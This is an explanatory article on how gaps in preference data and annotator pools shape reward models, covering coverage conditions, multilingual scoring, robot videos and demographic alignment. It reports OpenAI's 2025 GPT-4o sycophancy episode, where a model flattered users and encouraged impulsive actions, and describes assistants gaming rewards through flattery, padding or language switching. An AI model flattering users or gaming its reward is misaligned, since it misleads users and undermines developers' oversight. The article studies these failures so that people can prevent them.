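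Their method, Dope, summarizes the differences between responses in a matrix and chooses how often to ask each question so that the matrix's determinant is as large as possible. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights. The researchers prove that the same choice minimizes a bound on the largest prediction error for any question. Suppose 1,999 questions have responses that differ only in length, and one has responses that differ only in deference. Choosing 500 questions at random, with repeats allowed, would miss the deference question 78 percent of the time. The optimal design would use it for 250 of the 500 comparisons.

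On questions from Anthropic's early preference data, Dope ranked responses as accurately after 300 rounds of feedback as the best competing methods did after 1,000. On another dataset, it needed 150 rounds, compared with 500 for the closest competitor. The feedback came from a statistical model fitted to each dataset, so the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues leave reward models for large language models to future work.

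The design also depends on its starting features. It doesn't deliberately vary a behaviour that those features fail to capture, and it can concentrate the whole budget on a few hundred questions, which makes it less likely to cover that behaviour by accident. It also assumes that everyone has the same weights. A developer could use it to choose comparisons within each group of annotators, but would still have to decide how many comparisons each group gets.

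## What a reward model does when situations or behaviours were missing

However carefully a developer divides the budget, some situations and behaviours will never appear in the comparisons. The reward model still scores them, because it returns a number for any text. Part of that number comes from what the model learned from other data, and part may not reflect anyone's recorded preferences.

### A weight that no comparison tests

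Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, helpfulness and deference to the user:

reward = w_h × helpfulness + w_d × deference

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that an annotator picks response A over response B depends on how much the two differ on each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_h × (h_A − h_B) + w_d × (d_A − d_B))

If the two responses in every pair are equally deferential, the last term is always zero. The likelihood that training maximizes, which is the probability of the annotators' choices, is then the same for every value of w_d. Collecting ten times as many pairs of the same kind would not change this.

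The weight then depends on something other than the comparisons. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and if that model starts with a weight of 0.3 on deference, nothing in the comparisons corrects it. If the developer uses regularization, a penalty on large weights, the weight shrinks toward zero, but zero is also a guess, correct only if people don't care about deference. In a real neural network, learning about one feature can shift the weights on others, so an untested weight may drift, but no comparison moves it toward what people want. This is why models learned so little about traditional values from independently sampled candidates in the Community Alignment experiment.

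Suppose the comparisons correctly set the weight on helpfulness at 1.0, and the starting model leaves 0.3 on deference.

| Response | Helpfulness | Deference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| Blunt | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

The reward model scores the flattering response higher than the blunt one. If people are indifferent to deference, the flattering response should score a full point lower, and 73 percent of people would choose the blunt one. Any weight on deference above 0.2 produces the same wrong order. Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those pairs don't differ in deference either.

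Training the assistant makes the mistake matter much more, because a response too rare to appear in the dataset can become the usual answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who compared mental health surveys) derives that perfect training would multiply each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescale the results, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model wrote the blunt response 100 times as often as the flattering one. With β at 0.1, the half-point difference in reward multiplies the flattering response's relative probability by e^5, or about 148, so the trained assistant writes it about 1.5 times as often as the blunt one. With β at 0.05, it writes the flattering response about 220 times as often.

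### How much the starting model matters

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model keeps the values of the language model it is built from. It compares how ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

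Those ten models differed in their training, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs on another dataset, the gap narrowed substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

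More comparisons helped, so the likelihood was not completely flat and the datasets evidently contained some information about these values. Christian and colleagues didn't count how many pairs differed on achievement or relationships, so the remaining gap could reflect missing contrasts or slow learning. The experiment also used one-word answers, which are far from ordinary use. But it shows that two developers with the same preference dataset can end up rewarding different values because they started from different models.

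### Two features that always vary together

A weight can also be wrong when the feature varies in every pair. Suppose annotators care only about helpfulness, with a weight of 1.0, but whenever one response is a point more helpful than the other, it is also a point longer. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward model with a weight of 1.0 on helpfulness and 0 on length fits the annotators' choices perfectly, and so does one with the two weights swapped.

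The starting point again determines which of them training reaches. If the model starts with weights of 0 on helpfulness and 0.4 on length, training raises both equally until they add up to 1.0, at 0.3 and 0.7. A padded answer with helpfulness 1 and length 3 then scores 2.4, while a concise answer with helpfulness 2 and length 1 scores 1.3, even though people would choose the concise one 73 percent of the time.

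Real features are rarely so perfectly correlated, but annotators' labels don't show which feature they based a choice on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models therefore tend to learn surface-level correlations. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, likewise warn that a reward model may favour longer or more polite responses instead of better ones.

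### Coverage conditions in preference-learning theory

Theorists express both problems as a single condition on the data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, write φ for a list of a response's features and average the differences within pairs into a matrix:

Σ = average of (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

The data have uniform coverage if every eigenvalue of this matrix is above some positive number. The smallest eigenvalue is the average squared difference along the direction in which the pairs differ least. If deference never varies, that direction is deference, and the eigenvalue is zero. If helpfulness and length always rise together, that direction is "more helpful but shorter", and the eigenvalue is also zero.

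Nika and colleagues point out that this requirement is specific to preferences. When a learner observes rewards directly, the data only need to contain each kind of behaviour, but with preferences the behaviours have to differ within pairs.

An eigenvalue just above zero isn't much better than zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes this point about starting models, finding that even one capable of writing every response can leave some directions poorly covered. Suppose 12 of a developer's 12,000 comparisons differ in deference, by one point each, and annotators split almost evenly on them. The margin of error on the deference weight is then about 1.1, so an estimate of 0.3 could mean that people strongly like deference or strongly dislike it. With 1,200 such comparisons, the margin falls to 0.11.

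Uniform coverage is expensive, but according to later theory, it may be enough for the data to cover only the best policy, meaning the best way of responding. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures this coverage by averaging, over prompts, 1 divided by the probability that the sampling model writes the best response. The result is 20 if that probability is one in twenty for every prompt, and infinite if the model never writes the best response to some prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when the related measure used in reinforcement learning is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the behaviour that produced the data.

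The weaker condition suffices only if the developer is pessimistic and judges each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Suppose the deference weight could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the developer measures rewards against a response with no deference. The flattering response could then have a reward as low as 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, while the blunt one has a reward of 1.5 whatever the weight, so the pessimist chooses the blunt one. But a pessimist also avoids untested behaviour that people would have liked. *Pointwise or Pairwise* also notes that pessimism is harder to implement than choosing the highest estimated reward.

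These guarantees assume a fixed, known list of features. A neural reward model learns its own features during training, so the guarantees don't automatically apply to it. Developers can best use the condition by checking, for each axis, how often two responses to the same prompt differ on that axis without also differing on the features that usually accompany it.

### Reward models in other languages

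Multilingual benchmarks show that a reward model with a gap in its training data can still work well for one purpose and badly for another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI evaluators on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were trained reward models and four were general language models prompted to give scores. Only one, a prompted model, was trained specifically for multilingual evaluation.

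The evaluators usually ranked the better response above the worse one more than 90 percent of the time, so by this measure their rankings carried over well to other languages. But the scores themselves varied with the language. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew tended to get high scores, and English, French and Italian low ones. Among the reward models, scores tended to be higher for languages with less text on the web.

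The shift matters when a developer uses one cut-off for every language, for example to filter out harmful responses. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of all responses would pass. Because the content was identical, about half should have passed in each language, but pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. In one example, a user asked, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model correctly ranked a response that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

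Bradley-Terry training compares responses only within a prompt, and a Ukrainian translation is a different prompt from its English original, so training gives no reason to expect scores to match across the two languages. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that scores are comparable only between items or features that training comparisons connect. Zhou and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They find that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain about the text, although language still affects the score after they account for uncertainty. The two explanations are compatible, because the comparisons don't determine the score difference between languages and uncertainty could influence it.

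A separate cut-off for each language helps only if the system identifies the language correctly. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44 percent of the prompts as English, and the pass rate rose from 50 to 75 percent. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an assistant in training might earn higher rewards by switching languages. To prevent that, a developer would need some pairs with responses in two different languages.

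The good ranking results may not extend to languages with very little text. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested evaluators on images and text, added Kazakh because it considered none of the 23 languages low-resource. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models do worse in other languages than in English. In Zhou and colleagues' safety test, the model in the free speech example ranked 93 percent of pairs correctly in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian.

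### Reward models on other tasks

Reward models' accuracy also varies widely between tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most tasks, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The best model tested scored 98.4 percent on recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7 percent on safety, but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

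Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but unfamiliar prompts don't explain all of the drop. The original had one wrong response per prompt, while RewardBench 2 usually has three, which makes it harder to rank the correct response first. A model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent with one wrong response but, if its errors are independent, 73 percent with three.

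The better evidence about coverage comes from reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Skywork's dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, while Tulu 3's helped most with factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average for every starting model. But in mathematics, the starting model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models ten times as large, because the Qwen model was already good at mathematics.

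Malik and colleagues then trained assistants with 17 reward models, including some of these. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced assistants that did similarly well on nine other tests. But performance dropped significantly when the assistant's training prompts came from a different source than the reward model's. It dropped even more when the reward model and the assistant were built on different starting models. A developer should therefore worry less about a few points of average accuracy than about whether the prompts in its comparisons resemble those the assistant will train on.

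Newer evaluators have not removed these differences. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges that plan their evaluation or use tools, and found that most did worse than strong ordinary reward models on one demanding benchmark, particularly outside their best categories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on records of assistants using tools, and found that accuracy fell sharply on long tasks for all three types of evaluator. Good results on chat are therefore weak evidence of how well an evaluator judges agents, though missing data may not have caused the fall, since long records are harder for anyone to judge.

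### Robots and missing failures

Robotics is a clearer case of behaviour missing from the data, because researchers usually discard recordings of failures. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models that score videos of robots. ReWind learned from recordings of successes and from artificial failures made by altering those recordings. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained to predict a task's progress. GVL only prompts GPT-5 to judge the video.

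The researchers compared the models' rankings with those of people who had watched the robots perform. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on 52 to 62 percent for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement.

The mistaken rewards were mostly too high. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, but the rewards from ReWind and GVL keep rising. In successful recordings, a robot that gets further with the task is also doing it properly, so a model trained on them can reward progress without measuring how well the task is done. In the nut video, the robot gets further with the task while doing it badly.

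Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure would help GVL by adding them to its instructions. Written descriptions of failures made little difference, but videos of them improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. The hardest tasks improved, by about 10 percent, only when the examples also showed how the reward should fall at each moment.

The experiment supports collecting examples of failures, but it doesn't show that their absence caused the original errors. The researchers didn't retrain any model, and the examples came from the same benchmark and tasks as the test. Fine tool use may also be harder to judge from video, although people could judge it. The results for written descriptions suggest that describing a failure to a reward model may be a poor substitute for showing it an example.

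### OpenAI's sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

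Such a change can turn a penalty on flattery into a reward, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of −0.2 on deference and the user ratings have a weight of 0.5. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the combined reward, its weight on deference is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, so flattery still lowers the assistant's reward slightly. At 40 percent, the weight is +0.08, so flattery raises it.

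OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related behaviours such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

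The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In training, GPT‑4o's sycophancy looks more like the result of a faulty signal than a coverage gap. Users' ratings contained plenty of information about deference but favoured too much of it, just as LMArena visitors tend to vote against refusals. More ratings would have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong weight. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

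There was also a coverage gap, mainly in the evaluation. A test set with true and false claims from users, and both agreeable and challenging responses, could have shown the new weight before release. The ratings had a gap too, because users click a thumbs-up before they can know how advice to quit a job will turn out. OpenAI has not published the comparisons behind its primary reward, but it said this reward had restrained sycophancy, which suggests that deference varied in those comparisons. Adding more such pairs might therefore have helped less than giving the user ratings less weight.

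### When a gap does no harm

A gap in the data is harmless if the missing feature or situation follows a pattern the reward model has already learned. Suppose annotators compare clear and muddled answers about recipes and taxes, but never about gardening. If people value clarity equally in all three, and the model recognizes clarity in a gardening answer, it will rank the gardening answers correctly.

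The same reasoning fails when a feature's effect depends on the situation, as it does with agreement. Suppose a reward model learns a weight of 0.4 for agreement from a dataset of true claims. For the claim that vitamin C cures colds, the right weight might be −0.8, but the model will still apply 0.4 because it generalizes consistently from the covered cells.

A wrong weight may not matter if the assistant never writes responses that expose it. If the untested weight on deference is 0.3, a difference of at most one point in deference can't overturn a lead of more than 0.3 in helpfulness. The flattering response won earlier only because its deference reached 5. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model makes such extremes less likely, but it also limits how much the assistant can improve.

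The starting model can also fill a gap correctly, as Qwen did in mathematics. A developer has more reason to rely on it where answers are right or wrong than where people disagree about values, because the Llama and Gemma models already differed in their values before they were trained on the same comparisons. If the budget can't cover everything, comparisons in which the user is wrong are more important to include than comparisons about gardening.

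## What a reward model does when groups of people were missing

When a group of people is missing from a preference dataset, the remaining annotators' choices still determine the reward model's weights, so the model learns the preferences of the people who took part. A large enough imbalance among them can reverse which response scores higher. By contrast, when no comparison tests a behaviour, training leaves its weight undetermined.

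To confirm that an unbalanced sample has this theoretical effect in practice, researchers have to show that reward models fit some groups' views better than others', and that the choice of annotators is the reason. They have more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Whose opinions do rewards match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the American public. Elle took 493 multiple-choice questions from national opinion surveys, recorded the reward each model gave to every possible answer, and converted the rewards into shares of opinion:

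share of an answer = e^(its reward) / (sum of e^(reward) over all answers)

Converting rewards into shares this way extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, because the ratio of any two shares equals the odds that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. For example, one survey question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. If the answers "definitely", "probably", "probably not" and "definitely not" have rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 20, 53, 20 and 7 percent.

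Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of each demographic group:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn it into the other. If a group's answers to the robot question split 10, 30, 40 and 20 percent, W is 0.56 and the alignment on that question is 0.81.

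How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Elle used a different distance for this dataset because its options have no natural order. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). The models matched people from the American South with little formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

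This result is surprising if one expects reward models to reflect educated, liberal annotators, but the method may explain part of it. If a model's rewards are close together, its answer shares are nearly equal, which matches any group whose members are divided. A model that gives four answers 25 percent each has an alignment of 1 with a group that splits evenly, but only 0.67 with a group that splits 60, 30, 10 and 0. People with strong ideologies tend to agree with one another, so they would rank low in alignment with every model whose shares are fairly flat, whatever opinions it rewards. Comparing only each model's top answer with each group's most common answer would help rule this out.

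The agreement among the seven models is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because OpenAssistant developed three of them. On PRISM, where the groups' scores also come from different conversations, the rank correlations for individual attributes were only 0.08 to 0.66.

Elle did not compare the rankings with the makeup of the annotator pools. One of the models, Starling, was trained on labels from an AI system rather than from human annotators. If Starling shares the other models' ranking of groups, something besides the recruitment of annotators must contribute to that ranking.

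The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rankings may not hold for current ones. A newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, shows a related bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic attribute in each prompt and found that identical responses got higher rewards when the prompt specified a white or male person. If every response to a prompt gets the same bonus, it does little harm in training methods that compare those responses with each other. But for a given version of a prompt, the model also gave higher rewards to responses written for that version than to responses written for another, which would encourage an assistant to tailor its answers to race or sex. This bias concerns the people described in prompts, so it doesn't show whose opinions the model matches.

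### When the number of annotators creates a gap

A model can appear to fit one group better because more of its members rated each item. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people rate a comment 2 out of 5 for offensiveness and half rate it 4, and a model predicts this split exactly. If one group has a single annotator per comment, the only observed rating is either 2 or 4. Half of the model's prediction must move two points to match it, so the model's alignment with that group is 0.75. If the other group has four annotators per comment, their ratings are often close to an even split, and the average alignment is 0.91, even though the model fits both groups equally well.

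Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found this problem in real data. They asked 23 open language models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and compared the ratings with those of 971 annotators. The models were acting as judges and were not trained reward models, but the researchers measured alignment the same way Elle did. When the models weren't told whose perspective to take, they matched White annotators better than Black ones, by an average of 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

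Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, so the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed direction. The race gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but all of these models still matched White annotators better. The direction of that gap therefore looks real, though its original size was partly an artefact of the data.

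Anyone who checks a reward model against a dataset in which minorities supplied fewer ratings per item needs the same control. Otherwise, a developer could appear to close the gap by collecting more minority ratings for the test set, without changing the reward model.

### Missing people and missing dialects

Some apparent failures to represent a group may come from the text in the dataset rather than the people who judged it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. It used a set of rules to translate the prompts and responses of 1,843 items from the original RewardBench into the dialect. One rule drops "is", so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

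All 17 models chose the better response less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, or about 74 of the 1,843 items, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one model correctly favoured a refusal in the original English but favoured a response containing the PIN in the translation. These choices count as errors if the original labels still identify the better response after translation.

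The models also gave lower scores to responses translated into the dialect than to the same responses in mainstream English, a roughly medium to large difference (Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03). But the translations were not always natural. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the output of one part of the translation system 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are a poor imitation of a preference dataset. Even so, the reward models may partly have been penalizing awkward translations.

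Mire and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little of the dialect, and a dialect classifier detected very little of it in the public datasets used to train them. This doesn't show that Black annotators were missing, because annotators' own language enters a dataset only if they write prompts or responses. A developer could recruit many speakers of the dialect and still show them only mainstream English. Translating existing comparisons into the dialect would add such text without adding anyone's views. To reduce the drop in accuracy, a developer should start by adding text in the dialect.

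The annotators matter more when the question is what people want. When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role, so the models' preference isn't necessarily prejudice. Other speakers may feel differently, and a developer can't find that out by analysing text.

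### Training on one group's ratings

The most direct way to test whether annotators matter is to train models on ratings from different groups and compare the results. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the responses came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see a range of objectionable content.

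Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the tuned models' answers.

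| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with white participants' ratings |
| Women or men | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower with women's ratings |

All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models. The effects were also specific. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's did not significantly change emotional awareness. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model's behaviour even when the amount of data stays the same.

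GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts' idea of emotional awareness may differ from that of the Black participants, who had given the original responses higher marks. This result therefore doesn't show that white participants' ratings produce a better model. The researchers would need to show the tuned models' answers to new members of each group to learn whether people prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

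Some of the difference may also not come from the groups themselves. The participants' ratings came from a common pool of 1,761 prompts with responses, but with five ratings each, the groups probably did not rate exactly the same items. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Tuning two models on random halves of the same group would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

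How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned model, while using the majority's rating for each response reduced it by 15.8. This 8.4-point gap is larger than any difference between groups. Training only on responses that all raters agreed on reduced toxicity by 3.9 points, but because raters disagreed about 85 percent of the time, this left only about 260 items.

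In Ali and colleagues' study, averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all. This complicates their conclusion that disagreement carries useful information, because averaging hides who disagreed, as majority voting does. Majority voting may therefore do badly mainly because it discards how toxic people thought a response was. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, while the average of 2.3 preserves some of the third person's objection. A developer who can store only one label per response would do better to store the average.

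The study tuned language models directly with DPO, so it doesn't show separately what a reward model would learn. A similar effect is likely, because DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward model training. But someone would have to measure a reward model's scores to know how far a skew in its annotators carries over, and the same reward model could be used to train many assistants.

### Values that come from the starting model

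A group bias in a reward model can come from the starting model as well as from annotators. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in their values after identical preference training, and they traced the difference back to before that training. The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to words such as "success" and "love". This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on instructions or preferences.

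To find the words that most separated the two families, the researchers compared how likely the models were to give each possible one-word answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. They gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

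Changing the preference dataset made little difference to the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, even though the two datasets did not overlap. The number of comparisons the models learned from mattered more. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

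The experiment by Christian and colleagues is strong evidence that annotators don't fully determine a reward model's values. But they did not vary the annotators, and a preference for the word "freedom" isn't the view of any particular demographic group. The experiment shows that the starting model can bias a reward model, but not that it caused the group rankings Elle found.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) make a more direct argument about groups in *The Ghost Annotator*. They prompted four small Llama and Qwen models to rate harmful content, measured how badly each model's predictions fitted each annotator's ratings, and summarized each annotator's misfit scores in three numbers. They built a similar profile for each model, the "ghost annotator", from cases where its rating matched no human's. They then checked which annotators' profiles most resembled the ghost's.

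The group comparison used one dataset of offensive comments, whose annotators came from many parts of the world. If group made no difference, about 25 percent of each group would fall in the quarter of annotators nearest to the ghost. The researchers built the ghost from each of three other datasets, and each time only 21 or 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa fell in that quarter. This was the lowest share of the ten groups compared, even though these men were the largest group, with 169 annotators. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, at 28 or 29 percent.

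Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more people from a group may not bring models closer to its views, and they suggest that the pretraining text is the cause. The first conclusion doesn't follow from their results, because they used these annotators' ratings to test the models, not to train them, so the size of a group couldn't have affected the models. The results could show that the models differed from these men before anyone trained them on such ratings.

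Even that evidence is weak. With 169 people, a figure of 25 percent has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so 21 or 22 percent isn't clearly below it. The pattern appeared for all four models and all three other datasets, but these twelve comparisons reused the same annotators. When the ghost came from the same dataset as the annotators, the figures for these men ranged from 13 to 27 percent, and they were the most distant group for only two of the four models. The researchers did not examine the pretraining text, and all four models had also gone through instruction tuning, which could have introduced its own bias.

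Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning affects whose ratings a model matches. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Instruction tuning can include both written examples and preference data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the shift.

### Describing a missing group to the model

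If recruiting a group is difficult, a developer might describe it to the reward model instead. When Elle tested this, the effects were small, and the reward models usually matched a group better without the description. The descriptions covered 12 traits, such as age, income and religion, and were written as a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, or an answer to an interview question.

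Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from those of actual Black annotators, especially for offensive comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated these comments 0.052 higher than annotators did on average, but the description exaggerated this difference, raising the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

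Base models did improve for every group, but mostly because the descriptions corrected a general tendency to overrate how offensive comments were. A developer who uses a language model to simulate missing annotators therefore risks filling the dataset with stereotypes of them. The simulation would also be hard to check without ratings from the group it replaces.

### An experiment to separate the causes

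Christian and colleagues varied the starting model and held the preference data fixed. Ali and colleagues varied the annotators and found similar effects in seven starting models, but trained no reward models. To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the annotators, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. Two groups of annotators would judge the same pairs of responses, with the same number of labels per pair from each group. The researchers would then train a reward model for every combination of group and starting model, and test each one on new pairs that both groups had judged.

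The entries in this invented example are percentage points by which a reward model predicts group A's choices better than group B's:

| | Trained on group A | Trained on group B |
|---|---|---|
| First starting model | +9 | −3 |
| Second starting model | +5 | −7 |

Changing the annotators shifts the result by 12 points, and changing the starting model shifts it by 4, so here the annotators have three times the effect. If the top row were +9 and +8 and the bottom row +1 and 0, the starting model would be the main cause, and recruiting more of group B would hardly help.

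Researchers should compare these shifts rather than the individual entries. If group B is harder to fit because its members disagree more, that affects all four entries equally and cancels out when they subtract one entry from another. They should also train reward models on random halves of the same group to learn how large a shift can arise by chance.

The researchers also need to vary the amount of training data. More comparisons weaken the starting model's influence, so a study with 5,000 comparisons would probably exaggerate that influence. A study with 100,000 would be closer to what large developers do, but collecting that many labels from each group would be expensive. Community Alignment would be a cheaper start because it has several people's judgments on each of its shared prompts. The researchers could divide those people by political orientation or age, though some prompts may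 have too few people from one group.

For dialect, the experiment needs one more condition. Speakers of African American Language could judge mainstream English responses in one version of the dataset, and responses written in the dialect by other speakers in another. If only the second version made the reward model more accurate on the dialect, the missing text would be the cause of its lower accuracy. If the first version also helped, the speakers' judgments would be adding information that the usual annotators had missed.

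## Checking for missing axes before and after training

A gap in a preference dataset is cheapest to fix before anyone labels the responses, because the developer only has to generate different ones. After training, the developer has to buy more comparisons and retrain the reward model, so it makes sense to check the candidate responses before labelling them.

### Do the candidates differ?

For each axis on the developer's list, someone can read a random sample of candidate pairs and mark whether the two responses differ on it. If 20 percent of a 300-pair sample differ on an axis, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. If none of the 300 differ on deference, the true share is probably below 1 percent, so fewer than 120 of 12,000 comparisons would test it.

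The reader should also mark what else differs within each pair. Suppose 54 of the 300 pairs differ on refusal, but in 48 of them the refusal is also much shorter than the answer. Refusal then looks well covered, at about 2,160 of the 12,000 comparisons, but only about 240 of those would distinguish a dislike of refusals from a dislike of short responses.

A language model can mark far more pairs than a person can, but it shouldn't judge which response is better. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured responses that emphasized measurability, concreteness and emotions, while people tended to value flexibility, uncertainty and personal growth. It is safer to ask the model which response contains more of a given feature, and to compare a sample of its marks with a person's.

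### Differences that nobody listed

This check covers only the axes the developer has thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a method from Movva and colleagues, looks for recurring differences in the responses themselves. The first two of its three steps need no labels.

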